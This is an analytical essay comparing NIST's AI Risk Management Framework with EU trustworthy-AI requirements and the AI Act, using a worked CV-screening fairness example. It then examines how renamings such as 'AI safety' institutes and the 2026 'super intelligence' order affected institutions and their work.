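NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity.

NIST calls risk a "function" of likelihood and harm but gives no formula, so an organisation can treat one risk as more serious than another with the same expected harm. Suppose a hospital's booking system has one fault with a 50% chance this year of wrongly cancelling 20 appointments, and another with a 1% chance of wrongly cancelling 1,000. Each has an expected harm of 10 cancelled appointments. But the hospital could rebook 20 patients in a morning, while 1,000 at once might overwhelm it, so it could sensibly fix the second fault first. NIST also tells organisations to deal most urgently with risks of serious injury or death. It counts good consequences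 as well as bad ones, so a manager can weigh a system's benefits in the same exercise.

The framework contains no standard level of acceptable risk. Each organisation sets its own "risk tolerance", which NIST defines as readiness to bear risk to achieve objectives. Organisations should follow the law and any rules their industry has. Where there are none, they should "define reasonable risk tolerance". Two hospitals could therefore buy the same booking system, find the same two faults and reach opposite decisions, and both would be following the framework.

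NIST says developers should safely halt development and deployment if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or "catastrophic risks are present", and resume only when they can manage the risk. This single sentence is the closest the framework comes to AI safety in the narrow sense. A company that thinks its next model has a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping human control, a figure nobody can check, has to decide for itself whether a catastrophic risk is "present". NIST concedes that its method may not yet be "readily applicable" where people have not settled how much risk to tolerate, and loss of control looks like such a case.

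Organisations should also expect conflicts between the qualities they want. NIST gives the example of privacy techniques, which can make results less accurate when data is sparse and so affect decisions about fairness. Suppose a bank protects its customers' privacy by adding a random error of up to five to every count its analysts see. An error of five approvals changes the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points in a group of 5,000 applicants, but by ten points in a group of 50. With groups that small, the analysts could miss a real gap between groups or find one that isn't there.

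NIST gives two pieces of advice about such conflicts that don't fit together well. It describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which implies that high accuracy cannot make up for poor fairness. But it also tells organisations to balance the characteristics, which usually means accepting less of one to get more of another. An organisation could reconcile the two by setting a minimum for each characteristic and making trade-offs only above those minimums. NIST leaves the choice of minimums to human judgement.

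### Two lists of seven

The first column below lists NIST's seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The European expert group also listed seven items but divided the subject differently.

| NIST characteristic | Closest European requirement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety | NIST puts accuracy and robustness here, as the base for everything else |
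| Safe | Technical robustness and safety | A separate item only for NIST |
| Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety | A separate item only for NIST |
| Accountable and transparent | Accountability; transparency | One item for NIST and two in Europe, where accountability includes redress |
| Explainable and interpretable | Transparency | A separate item only for NIST |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | Europe adds the quality of the data |
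| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Europe adds involving the people affected |
| None | Human agency and oversight | NIST covers oversight in its procedures |
| None | Societal and environmental well-being | NIST covers some of this in its procedures |

The single European requirement on robustness and safety corresponds to three of NIST's characteristics. A warehouse robot that keeps to its route in any lighting is robust, but it isn't safe if it crosses a walkway fast enough to injure someone. A company that reports on both under one heading could describe only its lighting tests, and a reader might not notice that nobody had checked the speed. NIST's separate headings make that omission easier to spot. The practical difference is probably small, though, because the European assessment list has separate questions about safety, and a careful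 company would run much the same tests under either scheme.

The difference over human oversight matters more. NIST treats oversight as a way for an organisation to manage risk. Its procedures include defining who oversees a system and how, and it recommends being able to shut a system down as one safety measure. In Europe, oversight is a requirement in its own right. A system that sorted job applications very accurately and fairly, with nobody able to overrule it, might have all seven of NIST's characteristics but would still fail the first European requirement. The two versions of "trustworthy AI" are therefore not quite the same, by the test of whether an organisation could fully meet one aim and still fail another.

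On societal well-being, NIST's voluntary framework covers more than the binding AI Act, even though the European guidelines made well-being a requirement. NIST places human rights and the well-being of society and the planet at the centre of its diagram of an AI system's life, in a category called "People & Planet". The people in that category, such as environmental groups and affected communities, advise those who build and run the system. Well-being is not a characteristic that a system must have, but the framework's procedures include recording a system's likely effects on society and assessing the environmental impact of training it. The AI Act's core articles on high-risk systems mostly leave such effects out.

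NIST and the European approach agree more closely on fairness than the table suggests. Both recognise that a system can produce balanced results and still shut out disabled people. NIST adds that bias can occur without prejudice, and sorts it into three kinds. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, computational and statistical bias from data and algorithms, and human-cognitive bias from how people read a system's output. A statistician could find the second kind in a test report, but the third is more a psychologist's concern, since it might appear only when a recruiter treats the difference between scores of 71 and 69 as meaningful.

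### Four functions

The characteristics describe a system, while the framework's four "functions" describe the work people do on it. The tasks, which AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* reproduces in an archive of AI policy documents, come to roughly this:

- Govern: the organisation writes policies, names who is responsible for what, trains its staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans how to retire them. Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about risk.
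- Map: a team records what the system is for, whom it might affect, what it cannot do and how people will oversee it. The organisation then makes a first decision about whether to go ahead at all.
- Measure: testers choose suitable measures, evaluate the system for each characteristic and keep monitoring it after release.
- Manage: managers rank the risks, decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and record what remains.

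Governing continues throughout, and most organisations would start on a particular system by mapping. In AGORA's copy, NIST cautions that the tasks are not a checklist. An organisation may choose the tasks that suit it, and may leave a characteristic unmeasured if it documents the omission.

NIST's framework is the clearest official attempt to treat the whole subject as one job. The same four functions apply whether the risk is a data leak or a dangerous dose, and one manager could run the whole process. Evidence must still be collected separately, because the measuring function has different tasks for validity, safety, security, transparency, explanation, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. NIST also recommends that different people build and check a model. It expects organisations to save effort by handling AI risks together with cybersecurity and privacy risks, but does not estimate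 how much.

### A CV-screening tool under both systems

In a made-up example, a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and shortlists applicants. An employer tests it on 2,000 past applications, 1,000 from each of two groups. The tool shortlists 300 people from group A and 210 from group B, so the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and group B's rate is 0.70 of group A's (21 ÷ 30). Experienced recruiters had already judged whether each applicant was qualified, and the tool's decisions match their judgements in 86% of cases.

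The software company retrains the tool. The new version shortlists 270 and 240 people, or 27% and 24%, which raises the ratio to 0.89. But it agrees with the recruiters only 84% of the time, which means 320 disagreements instead of 280. Because the shortlist still has 510 names, each extra unqualified person takes the place of a qualified one, which counts as two errors. The 40 extra errors therefore mean 20 fewer qualified people on the shortlist.

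Some of that loss may not be real. If the recruiters tended to underrate people in group B, a tool that disagreed with them more often could be making better choices. The employer cannot tell from these figures and would have to find out how people from both groups performed once hired.

Under NIST's framework, the employer should have set its limits before it saw the results. Three employers with different limits would reach three different decisions:

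| The employer's limits | Original tool (ratio 0.70, accuracy 86%) | Retrained tool (ratio 0.89, accuracy 84%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at least 0.80, accuracy at least 80% | Reject | Use |
| Accuracy at least 85%, no limit on the ratio | Use | Reject |
| Ratio at least 0.80, accuracy at least 85% | Reject | Reject |

The third employer has to ask for a better tool, relax one of its limits or go on reading CVs by hand. The second employer would struggle to call its choice trustworthy under NIST's description, which includes fairness. But it has completed the fairness task in AGORA's copy, which is to evaluate bias and document the results.

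All three would keep much the same records. These would cover the tool's purpose, the harm it could do and how likely that is, both sets of test results, the arrangements for oversight, the reasons for the final decision and the remaining risk. All three should also give applicants a way to report problems and appeal. But no outside body checks any of this, and an employer that kept no records would not break any NIST rule.

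Discrimination law sets a limit from outside the framework. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. The original tool's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give adverse-impact cases less priority, but rejected applicants can still sue. NIST tells organisations to follow the law, so the second employer may have had no right to set the limit it chose.

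In the European Union, neither the employer nor the software company can conclude that CV screening needs no special care, because the AI Act lists tools that filter job applications among its high-risk uses. Most of the duties fall on the software company, as the provider. It has to run a risk-management process, examine its data for bias, write the technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and state the tool's accuracy in the instructions. It then does its own assessment of the tool and adds the CE mark. The employer, as the deployer, has to put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that the tool is used to help make decisions about them.

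The Act doesn't contain a figure for the largest tolerable gap either. The remaining risk has to be "acceptable" and the accuracy "appropriate", and the software company is the first to judge what those words mean. At this stage its position is much like that of the American employer with its table of limits. But under the Act, a regulator can demand the file, disagree with the company's judgement and order it to fix the tool or take it off the market.

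European discrimination law also requires an employer to justify a neutral-looking practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The employer has to show that the practice serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. It could argue that the original tool finds 20 more qualified people, but the retrained version does nearly as well with a much smaller gap, so it would be difficult to defend the original as necessary. An American employer that followed NIST's advice would have recorded the same comparison, which might be equally useful to a rejected applicant's lawyer.

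Suppose the employer buys the retrained tool, and a year later the ratio has slipped back to 0.70 because different people are applying. Under NIST's framework, whoever is responsible for monitoring should notice, and the employer should have a procedure for switching the tool off. If the employer keeps using it anyway, NIST can do nothing. Under the AI Act, a software company that learns its tool no longer meets the requirements has to correct, withdraw or disable it. The company may also have to report a serious incident, which can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. From December 2027, when these rules start to apply, it could be fined for breaking them up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum would be €30 million.

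Neither system does much good if nobody checks the selection rates. The employer may never calculate them again, and the software company may not have access to them. The threat of a fine gives the European company a stronger reason to check, but regulators with few inspectors will probably find most problems only after somebody complains.

### Rights and risk

The common summary that Europe protects rights and America manages risk is misleading as a description of the two texts. The CV example does show some truth in it, since a European employer has to justify the disadvantage to group B, while an employer following NIST's framework only has to weigh it and write it down.

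The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some, puts heavy requirements on others, requires only transparency for a third set and leaves the rest almost unregulated. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. NIST's definition is nearly the same but also includes good consequences. NIST calls its framework "rights-preserving" and counts threats to civil liberties among the harms that organisations should manage. It also uses the word "trustworthy" as freely as the European Commission does.

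NIST also uses "responsible", and gives each term a different meaning. "Responsible" describes how people behave when they develop and use AI, "trustworthy" describes the systems they produce, and "safe" is one quality of a trustworthy system. Managing risk is part of behaving responsibly. It makes systems more trustworthy, which is supposed to "cultivate public trust". Separating the terms this way is better than using them interchangeably. The step from trustworthy systems to public trust is the weakest, because users often cannot tell a trustworthy system from an untrustworthy one, as Jones and colleagues found with people who got no feedback.

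The two approaches still differ in how they treat an individual. Risk calculations add up effects across many people, so a large benefit to some can outweigh a small loss to others. A right belongs to one person, who can insist on it even when the overall benefit exceeds the harm. European law doesn't make rights absolute, and courts there routinely weigh them against other interests. But the person in group B whom the tool rejected can at least challenge the decision, and the employer has to answer. American discrimination law offers a similar protection, which is one more reason not to treat NIST's framework as the whole of the American approach.

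### Attempts to align the two

EU and US officials saw early on that companies would have to deal with two sets of terms. In December 2022 the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy, published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management. It outlined work on shared terminology, international standards and tracking new risks. A first list of 65 terms followed in May 2023, with definitions drawn from documents both sides already used, and an updated edition came out in April 2024.

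A shared list of terms can prevent some expensive misunderstandings, such as an American engineer and a European auditor testing different things under the name "robustness". But it would not specify how robust the system has to be, and it would not have helped the three employers, who could agree on what a selection rate is and still disagree about whether 0.70 is acceptable.

NIST has also produced "crosswalks", tables that match its items with those in other documents. An early one compared the seven characteristics with the proposed AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and other documents. Later ones cover an international standard for managing AI (ISO/IEC 42001), Singapore's testing framework and Japan's guidelines for business. A company that has done the work for one document can use a crosswalk to see which parts it might reuse for another. For example, the maker of the CV tool could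 put the same selection rates in its European technical documentation and in an American customer's risk file.

Two items in the same row can still need different evidence. NIST's task on fairness concerns the system, while the AI Act's main article on bias concerns the data used to train and test it. Suppose the CV tool learned from equal numbers of good applicants from both groups, with no obvious errors in the data. It may still favour unbroken employment, and if more people in group B have taken time off to care for children, fewer of them will reach the shortlist. This would show up in a check of the tool's output but not in a count of how many people from each group are in the data. An output check can also miss a problem in the data, because a tool trained on badly skewed data may, by luck, shortlist both groups at equal rates on one set of applications.

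A crosswalk's structure also depends on which list it starts from. A table with one row for each of NIST's characteristics has no obvious place for human oversight, so a company could work through every row and still bring a system to Europe that has no stop button. Following the NIST AI RMF, however carefully, gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. For that, a company has to follow a harmonised European standard or, where the Commission has adopted them, its common specifications.

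### The revision

The American approach may soon change. In its July 2025 plan for AI policy, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*.

The instruction, read literally, would remove very little. Neither "misinformation" nor "climate change" appears in the framework's chapters on risk and trustworthiness, or in its tables of tasks for governing, mapping and measuring. Misinformation is more prominent in a companion document on generative AI that NIST published in 2024. A heading under the govern function makes diversity, equity and inclusion priorities for the workforce that manages AI risk. NIST could delete that heading without changing any of the seven characteristics.

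Under a broader reading, NIST might decide that the task on environmental impact is about climate change, or that fairness belongs with diversity, equity and inclusion. If it dropped fairness from the list, the original CV tool, with its ratio of 0.70, would no longer lack one of the qualities of a trustworthy system, even though neither the tool nor the employer's duties under discrimination law would have changed. Fairness would also join human oversight and societal well-being as a European requirement with no American counterpart.

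NIST has not made clear which reading it will follow. The online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) repeats the instruction, and in August 2026, more than a year after the plan came out, it still described the revision as in progress. No revised text seems to have appeared since. NIST reserves a new first digit for major changes, so version 1.1 would suggest a light edit and version 2.0 a real rewrite. Organisations are still working with the text of January 2023, which has kept its name, although NIST's *Super intelligence* page, which links to it, has been renamed.

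NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a "profile" on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile applies the general framework to a particular setting, and this one will suggest practices that operators might consider when they use AI. Operators don't yet have the detailed guidance because the profile itself is still to come. The EU's high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in running electricity, gas or water supplies, so developers of such AI will have duties there, while the NIST profile will only offer suggestions.

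The engineering may still be fairly similar. Electricity grid operators on both sides of the Atlantic want to know whether a control system will fail in a storm or under attack, and most people agree on what failure means in this case. Disagreements about how to measure fairness, which take up much of the CV example, hardly arise.

In August 2026 NIST also published a draft on how organisations should test their AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework offers a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own evaluations instead of relying on one test for everybody. This fits the rest of NIST's approach, which leaves choices to the organisation that knows the setting. European standards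 bodies, by contrast, are trying to write common standards that any provider can follow and any regulator can recognise.

A test that suits one employer's vacancies may well be more informative than a general one. But if two software companies each design their own test, an employer who wants the fairer of their CV-screening tools cannot simply compare the scores. One company might report selection rates for all applicants, and the other only for qualified ones. NIST's draft templates for public documentation, released in July 2026, could help a little if companies used them to explain what they measured. The employer might still have to run both tools on the same CVs.

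## How shared labels build institutions and what renaming changes

NIST's risk framework has kept its name since January 2023, but the institute that NIST set up that November to test advanced AI has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. Whether such changes matter depends on what a label does for an institution.

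Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, explain how a label can help to create a field. Scientists use an umbrella term to tell officials why their research matters, and officials use it to tell scientists what they would like to fund. The process has roughly five steps:

1. Scientists package a promise. They gather different lines of research under one name and offer it to funders as an investment, in words that suit the political agenda.
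2. Funders adopt the name. Officials have to justify their budgets, so they look for a phrase that makes sense to both scientists and politicians.
3. One event fixes the label. A large public commitment brings the scientists' offer and the funders' demand together, which Rip and Voß call "clinching".
4. Institutes form, along with journals, conferences and degree courses that carry the name.
5. People struggle over who belongs. Once the name brings in money, it matters who may use it.

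The last two steps overlap, since people argue about boundaries while the institutes are still forming. The middle step is the hardest to spot because nobody can tell at the time whether an announcement will establish a label.

### Nanotechnology

Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974, but it took about 25 years to become an umbrella term. From the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler used it for "molecular manufacturing", the idea of machines that build things molecule by molecule, and promoted this idea through the Foresight Institute, founded in 1986. Most scientists who worked at the nanoscale were happy to call their subject materials science or chemistry. The inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope did not mention nanotechnology in their acceptance speech when they won a Nobel Prize in 1986, and people only later added the prize to the field's history.

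A name and some public money were not enough. Britain started a National Initiative on Nanotechnology in 1986, and it failed to interest industry.

In the United States, Mihail Roco, an adviser at the National Science Foundation, called a meeting in 1997 to bring together nanotechnology projects scattered across agencies. A working group of those agencies met throughout 1998 and drew up a plan. In June 1999 the chemist Richard Smalley told a congressional committee that a golden era was about to begin and somebody bold should "put a flag in the ground". President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in early 2000.

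Other governments then compared their spending with America's and argued that they must not fall behind. Research centres put "nanotechnology" in their names. Publishers had 18 journals on the subject by 1998. By 2010 they had launched 165, of which 142 were still being published. Rip and Voß treat the American initiative as the decisive event, but they also say centres had begun to rename themselves before it. The initiative probably sped up an existing trend, but the journal figures don't measure by how much.

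At first the new label didn't change laboratory work much. Scientists had larger budgets and a new job title, "nanoscientist", but many continued with what already interested them. By the late 2000s, politicians wanted results from the funding. In the Netherlands, one research consortium had been able to present its themes as basic science with some possible uses, but its publicly funded successor had to tie much of its work to energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed it to spend 15% of its budget on research related to risk. Much of the change in the work came years after the new name, which is a reason to be careful about judging any renaming in its first few months.

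Federal funding for nanotechnology worked against Drexler. When the term was still minor, Drexler's vision gave it much of its appeal, and even Smalley had found Drexler's meetings inspiring. Once there was federal money for work under that name, mainstream scientists wanted to keep molecular manufacturing out of the field, and it became common to call it science fiction. Drexler replied that mainstream scientists were doing only superficial nanotechnology and that molecular manufacturing was the deep kind, but lost the argument.

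Stix and Maas use this quarrel with Smalley as a warning against division. Rip and Voß call the 2003 debate "orchestrated" and see it as part of deciding who could use the label. Both readings may be right, since the dispute could have damaged the field's public image while helping the scientists who stayed inside it.

### Did Bletchley fix the label "AI safety"?

Rip and Voß wrote a decade before any government had an AI safety institute, so what follows applies their theory to a case they did not study.

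The early history of AI safety fits the idea that shared labels help build institutions. Bostrom's book raised public concern, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented work that machine-learning researchers could do on ordinary models as part of AI safety. Philanthropists paid for much of the early work. In April 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million, and in November it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute at about the same time.

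Japan followed with its own institute in February 2024, and South Korea and Canada did the same that November. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link these bodies in an international network. That same month, Singapore gave the name "AI Safety Institute" to its Digital Trust Centre, a university centre that had existed since June 2022, much as existing centres adopted the word "nanotechnology" once it had begun to attract money and attention. The change also replaced "trust" with "safety" in the organisation's name.

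Two facts count against the reading that the Bletchley summit settled the label. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The three adjectives suggest that his government had not settled on one label. The UK, which hosted the summit, also dropped "safety" from its own institute's name 15 months after the summit.

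The label is still in use, though. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding over four years. If a fixing event can only be recognised afterwards, it may be too early to say whether Bletchley was one.

Sustainability research, the other case that Rip and Voß examine, may be a better match. It never had one decisive event. "Sustainability science", "global change research" and "earth system science" competed, and each found its own sponsors, a process Rip and Voß call local clinchings. Something similar seems to have happened with AI. Companies settled on "responsible AI" from about 2017, the European Commission on "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and the governments at Bletchley on "AI safety" in 2023. This would help explain why nobody has managed to merge the labels. Each has its own offices, budgets and job titles, and the people who hold those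 jobs have something to lose if the labels merge.

The struggle over who belongs has also gone differently than it did in nanotechnology, where mainstream scientists pushed out the vision that had made the term famous. The British institute kept the original concern about losing control of AI and dropped the work on bias.

### The British and American institutes

Outsiders can see a change of name more easily than a change of work. Suppose an institute has 100 staff, of whom 60 test whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, 25 study loss of control and 15 study bias. It could take a new name without changing any of this work. If it takes a new name and also moves the 15 people who study bias to the weapons and cyberattack tests, 15% of the work changes. If it keeps its name but moves 30 people to those tests, leaving 5 on loss of control and 5 on bias, 30% of the work changes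 and probably nobody outside will notice.

Britain announced on 14 February 2025 that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. According to the same announcement, it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI. The institute's founding plans had included AI's effects on society, so its scope did narrow, though in an area peripheral to its work.

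Most other things about the institute stayed the same. It kept testing advanced models, and the government did not replace its leaders or announce a budget cut. The institute even expanded its work on AI safety in the narrow sense, launching a £15 million fund in July 2025 for research on alignment, which here means making sure that AI systems do what people intend. If "security" means protection against deliberate attacks, as Lin, Sun and Shroff propose, the new name describes this work less well than the old one did, because a model can slip out of its developers' control without any attacker being involved.

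In the United States, the policy changed before the institute's name did. A January 2025 order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The institute's first director left in February. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name and complained that people had long used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed center was to develop voluntary standards, test models for risks to national security, assess rival countries' models, and guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

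The last two of these were new priorities, and the center soon published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Testing for dangerous abilities began before the change, when the institute worked with its British counterpart on tests of unreleased models and drafted guidance on misuse. The center's recent work is much the same. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. In November the center asked for comments on a draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives someone with a task, such as making a weapon, beyond what they could manage without it.

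Money and staff are harder to compare. The institute received $10 million in March 2024, which observers considered small for a country with so many of the leading AI companies. The renaming came with no new budget. The institute's leadership has also been unstable. Chris Fall resigned as director in July after three months in the job, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

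The latest renaming came with a more important proposal. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Reuters still describes the center as evaluating advanced models "for safety and capabilities", more than a year after "safety" was removed from its name.

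People trust a standards agency partly because it is distant from politics. The extra "S" in the center's initials doesn't affect that trust, but reporting to the White House could, even if the same people run the same tests. A company whose model fails may suspect a political motive, and a rival may suspect one when the model passes.

### The consortium, the network and the summits

In February 2024, NIST also formed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members, including Microsoft and Anthropic. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that removed references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added a priority on reducing "ideological bias". The consortium kept its name for more than a year after that, until May 2026, almost a year after NIST renamed the institute.

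The international network, by contrast, took a new name for fairly familiar work. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. Its members were already doing measurement and evaluation. In July 2025, for example, they ran a joint exercise on how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and for cybersecurity risks. Outsiders could guess from the new name what the members did, but without "safety" they could no longer tell why the members met. Leaving the word out made membership easier for a government that disliked it.

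The summits changed the most. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, South Korea an "AI Seoul Summit" in 2024, France an "AI Action Summit" in 2025 and India an "AI Impact Summit" in 2026. The British summit, at Bletchley, was mainly about severe risks from the most advanced models. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing such risks. Much more of the Paris summit was about investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that growth should come first, and both the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The United States had cancelled a plan to send staff from its safety institute.

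Someone worried about catastrophe could fairly call this a loss, while a delegate from a poorer country, who had little use for a discussion of models that only a few companies can build, might call it an improvement. The new titles were accurate either way, and calling the Paris meeting an "AI Safety Summit" would have been more misleading.

### "Super intelligence"

Since the autumn of 2026, NIST's documents have used "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST changed the term because of an order President Trump signed on 29 September, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order requires federal agencies to use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Old rules, contracts and grants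 are exempt.

The new name covers the same technology. Stanciuc reports that the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, and cites the same section of the law as Trump's order of January 2025. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. An email spam filter fits this definition, so it now counts as a form of super intelligence in federal documents. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to advise on whether it should replace the old one.

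The reasons for the change were about image. Stanciuc says that Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds, as Stanciuc reports, that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. In June, an order on the same technology, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), still had "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

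NIST had retitled its main page on the subject by the day after the order. The center got its new name in October, but NIST did not rename the risk framework.

Some of the new wording describes earlier events. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 people on 14 May, over four months before the order. The report deals with attacks on "SI systems" and with harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, none of which depends on the systems being super-intelligent. Another bulletin from NIST (2026) announces a draft on "adversarial machine learning", the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against them. NIST published an edition with the same title in March 2025. The new draft concentrates on attacks against agents and has a new index for them. These changes reflect how people now use AI and would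 have made sense under either name.

So this is almost pure relabelling, but it still causes problems. In AI safety, "superintelligence" has meant a system far more capable than people at almost everything, as it does in Bostrom's title. A researcher who searches federal documents for work on the dangers of such systems will now find reports on ordinary software. Anyone who counts documents by keyword, as CSET did with research papers, could conclude that the US government nearly stopped working on AI in October 2026. European law and international standards still use "AI", so the tables that match NIST's terms with theirs now need to cover one more difference.

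Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. Linehan (2026), in *Donald Trump’s rebranding of AI is doomed from the start*, argues that such rebranding campaigns always have less influence than how people choose to speak. That is probably true of conversation, but institutions can keep using a word for a long time even if few other people do.

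The American nanotechnology initiative of 2000 offered scientists money to adopt a name that some of them already wanted, whereas the order of 2026 mostly requires officials to change their paperwork. The order does have some support outside government. Six technology executives, including Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed Trump's copy. A few days later Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* describes as a four-member team to coordinate the government's work. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reports that Elon Musk then agreed to rename SpaceXAI. If funders begin to ask for "SI" in grants and contracts, researchers will probably write it in their applications even if they don't say it in conversation.

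### Companies, and the complaint about dilution

Companies rename and reorganise their teams more often than governments do, and with less explanation. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off what remained of its "ethics and society" team, which had worked with product designers, but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company policy. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI work. OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team in July 2023 to work on controlling systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

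Firms usually defend such changes by saying that specialists do more good when they work alongside the people who build the product. This can be true, because an engineer who hears about a problem in the first week can fix it more easily than one who reads about it in a review before launch.

But a separate team may also have had the power to say no to a release. Suppose a company has 20 people checking its models, and their manager can delay a release. The company then moves all 20 to product teams, where they run the same tests but report to managers whose bonuses depend on launching on time. Nobody whose main job is safety can delay a launch any more. A company that wanted to show it had only reorganised could publish who now has that authority, which would be more informative than a statement that it remains committed to responsible AI.

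A name can also stay the same while the work it describes changes, and some people think this happened to "AI safety". They had used the term to mean preventing AI from killing everyone. As it became popular, other people applied it to offensive chatbot answers, privacy and biased decisions, and companies used it for filters that mainly protect their reputations. From about 2022, some of those worried about extinction, including the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, began to say "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead. The phrase probably appeals to them partly because companies are unlikely to adopt such a clumsy name.

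The complaint that "safety" has been diluted has some basis, since very few safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count were mainly about dangers such as loss of control. But engineers had used the word for everyday hazards long before anyone applied it to AI, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already dealt with ordinary accidents, so the broad meaning isn't simply a later corruption of a narrow one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would see much of the alleged dilution as progress, because it lets more kinds of harm compete for attention.

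Drexler, an early advocate of nanotechnology, similarly tried to recover the word's earlier meaning after it became popular, by using the term "deep" nanotechnology. He ended up outside the field. People worried about extinction from AI have done better, since governments and companies still fund research on loss of control, often under other names.

### When a new name helps

Renaming can correct a misleading impression. In the 1980s hospitals dropped the word "nuclear" from nuclear magnetic resonance imaging, partly because it frightened patients. The scanners use no radioactive material, so the new name, magnetic resonance imaging, was less misleading, and it also kept people from refusing a useful test.

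Renaming the American institute may have protected its work. An administration that wanted AI dominance and disliked the word "safety" could have closed it. Instead, it became a center with "standards" and "innovation" in its name, and it still tests models for dangerous abilities. Nobody can check what would have happened without the new name, and this defence of renaming is also convenient for officials who wanted to drop part of the work. It is more convincing when applied to the tests for dangerous abilities, which survived largely intact, than to the consortium's references to fairness, which disappeared.

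The cases sort roughly as follows:

| Case | Did the name change? | Did the work change? |
|---|---|---|
| British institute, 2025 | Yes | Somewhat: bias out, crime in, most testing continued |
| American institute, 2025 | Yes | Yes: new duties abroad, though tests for dangerous abilities continued |
| American institute, 2026 | Yes | Little so far, but a plan to move senior officials |
| NIST consortium | Yes, in 2026 | Yes, but in 2025, under the old name |
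| International network, 2025 | Yes | Little |
| Summit series | Yes | Yes, towards growth and public benefit |
| NIST documents, autumn 2026 | Yes | Not because of the name |
| Company teams | Often | Often, mainly in who can stop a release |
| "AI safety" as a research label | No | Yes, it became broader |

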